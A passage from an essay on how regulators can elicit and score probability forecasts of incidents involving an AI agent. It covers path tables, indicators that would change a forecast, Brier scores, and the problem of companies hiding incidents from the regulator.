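Summing over paths is mathematically correct, but the claim that people or models forecast better when a rule requires it is mostly an inference. The tournament rationales provide almost no evidence on this, and CHAIN's success may be due as much to its other techniques.

Forecasters are most likely to leave out the last row of the table. Without it, the forecast would be 9%, and the analyst would be assuming that nothing can go wrong while the agent stays as it is. The figure for that row can't come from a story, because it covers whatever the analyst has not thought of, so past incidents are a better guide. If one of the 4 earlier incidents had involved an agent with no change in its powers or its model, the company would know that incidents can happen without such changes.

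Three or four paths are probably enough. Each extra path needs two more numbers, and a forecaster who has to invent twenty numbers may produce a table that looks exact but isn't. The regulator should be able to see which numbers come from records and which are guesses.

### Naming evidence that would change the forecast

ICD 203 already calls for analysts to give indicators that would change their judgments. That this makes the judgments more accurate is still an inference. Karvetski and colleagues include a statement of what would make the forecaster update among their sixty patterns, but they do not single it out as one of those with the largest weights.

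The table of paths already contains such indicators. If the company gives the agent authority to pay, the forecast should rise from 11% to 20%. If the regulator learns that neither change will happen, it should fall to about 3%. Because the analyst wrote these numbers down in advance, nobody can later claim that the 11% already accounted for the new fact.

If the figures in the table are right, the regulator can work out how much this knowledge is worth. A forecast of 11% has an expected Brier score of 0.11 × 0.89, or 0.098. Someone who learned at the start which path the company would take, and used the figure for that path, would expect

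0.3 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.21 + 0.6 × 0.032 = 0.088

Avoiding the exaggerated story gains 0.072, the difference between the two analysts, which is about seven times the 0.01 gained by knowing which path the company will take.

With a language model, the company can test the stated indicators. It can add a sentence to the prompt saying that the agent now has authority to pay, run the forecast several times, and check whether the average rises as described in the explanation. If the average barely changes, the indicator was not much use.

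### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

Scoring is the best-tested item for forecasts of real events because of Chang and colleagues' tournament, although their forecasters were volunteers with no product to protect. Neither ICD 203 nor the three articles of the AI Act include scoring, apart from the general statement of accuracy in Article 13.

A single outcome is nearly useless for judging which analyst forecasts better. If this agent does have an incident, the first analyst scores 0.42 and the second 0.79, so a regulator that looked only at this case would prefer the worse forecaster. Suppose instead that both analysts give the same forecasts for ten such agents, each with a true risk of 8%. The first analyst gets the better total only if three or more of the ten have incidents, which happens about 4% of the time, so ten cases are usually enough to reveal an exaggeration this large.

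Smaller errors take far longer to find. The regulator would need about 900 independent cases to be 95% sure that a forecaster who always says 8% will outscore one who always says 11%. The regulator would do better to pool forecasts from many companies and look for serious errors than to rank careful forecasters.

Companies could also cheat by hiding incidents. If the second analyst's company hid one, the analyst's score for that case would improve from 0.79 to 0.01. Even honest forecasters can misreport their results, as the trial lawyers did, so the regulator can't rely on their reports. Someone else should record the outcomes, such as an auditor with access to the agent's logs.

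A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. The managers might read the 35% and decide to keep the approval step. Nothing then goes wrong, and the forecast looks wrong. The table of paths partly solves this, because the regulator can score the figure for the path the company took. If the approval step stayed and the model did not change, the regulator should score the second analyst on 3%. The first analyst gave only one number, so the regulator can't tell whether the 35% was a bad forecast or a useful warning.
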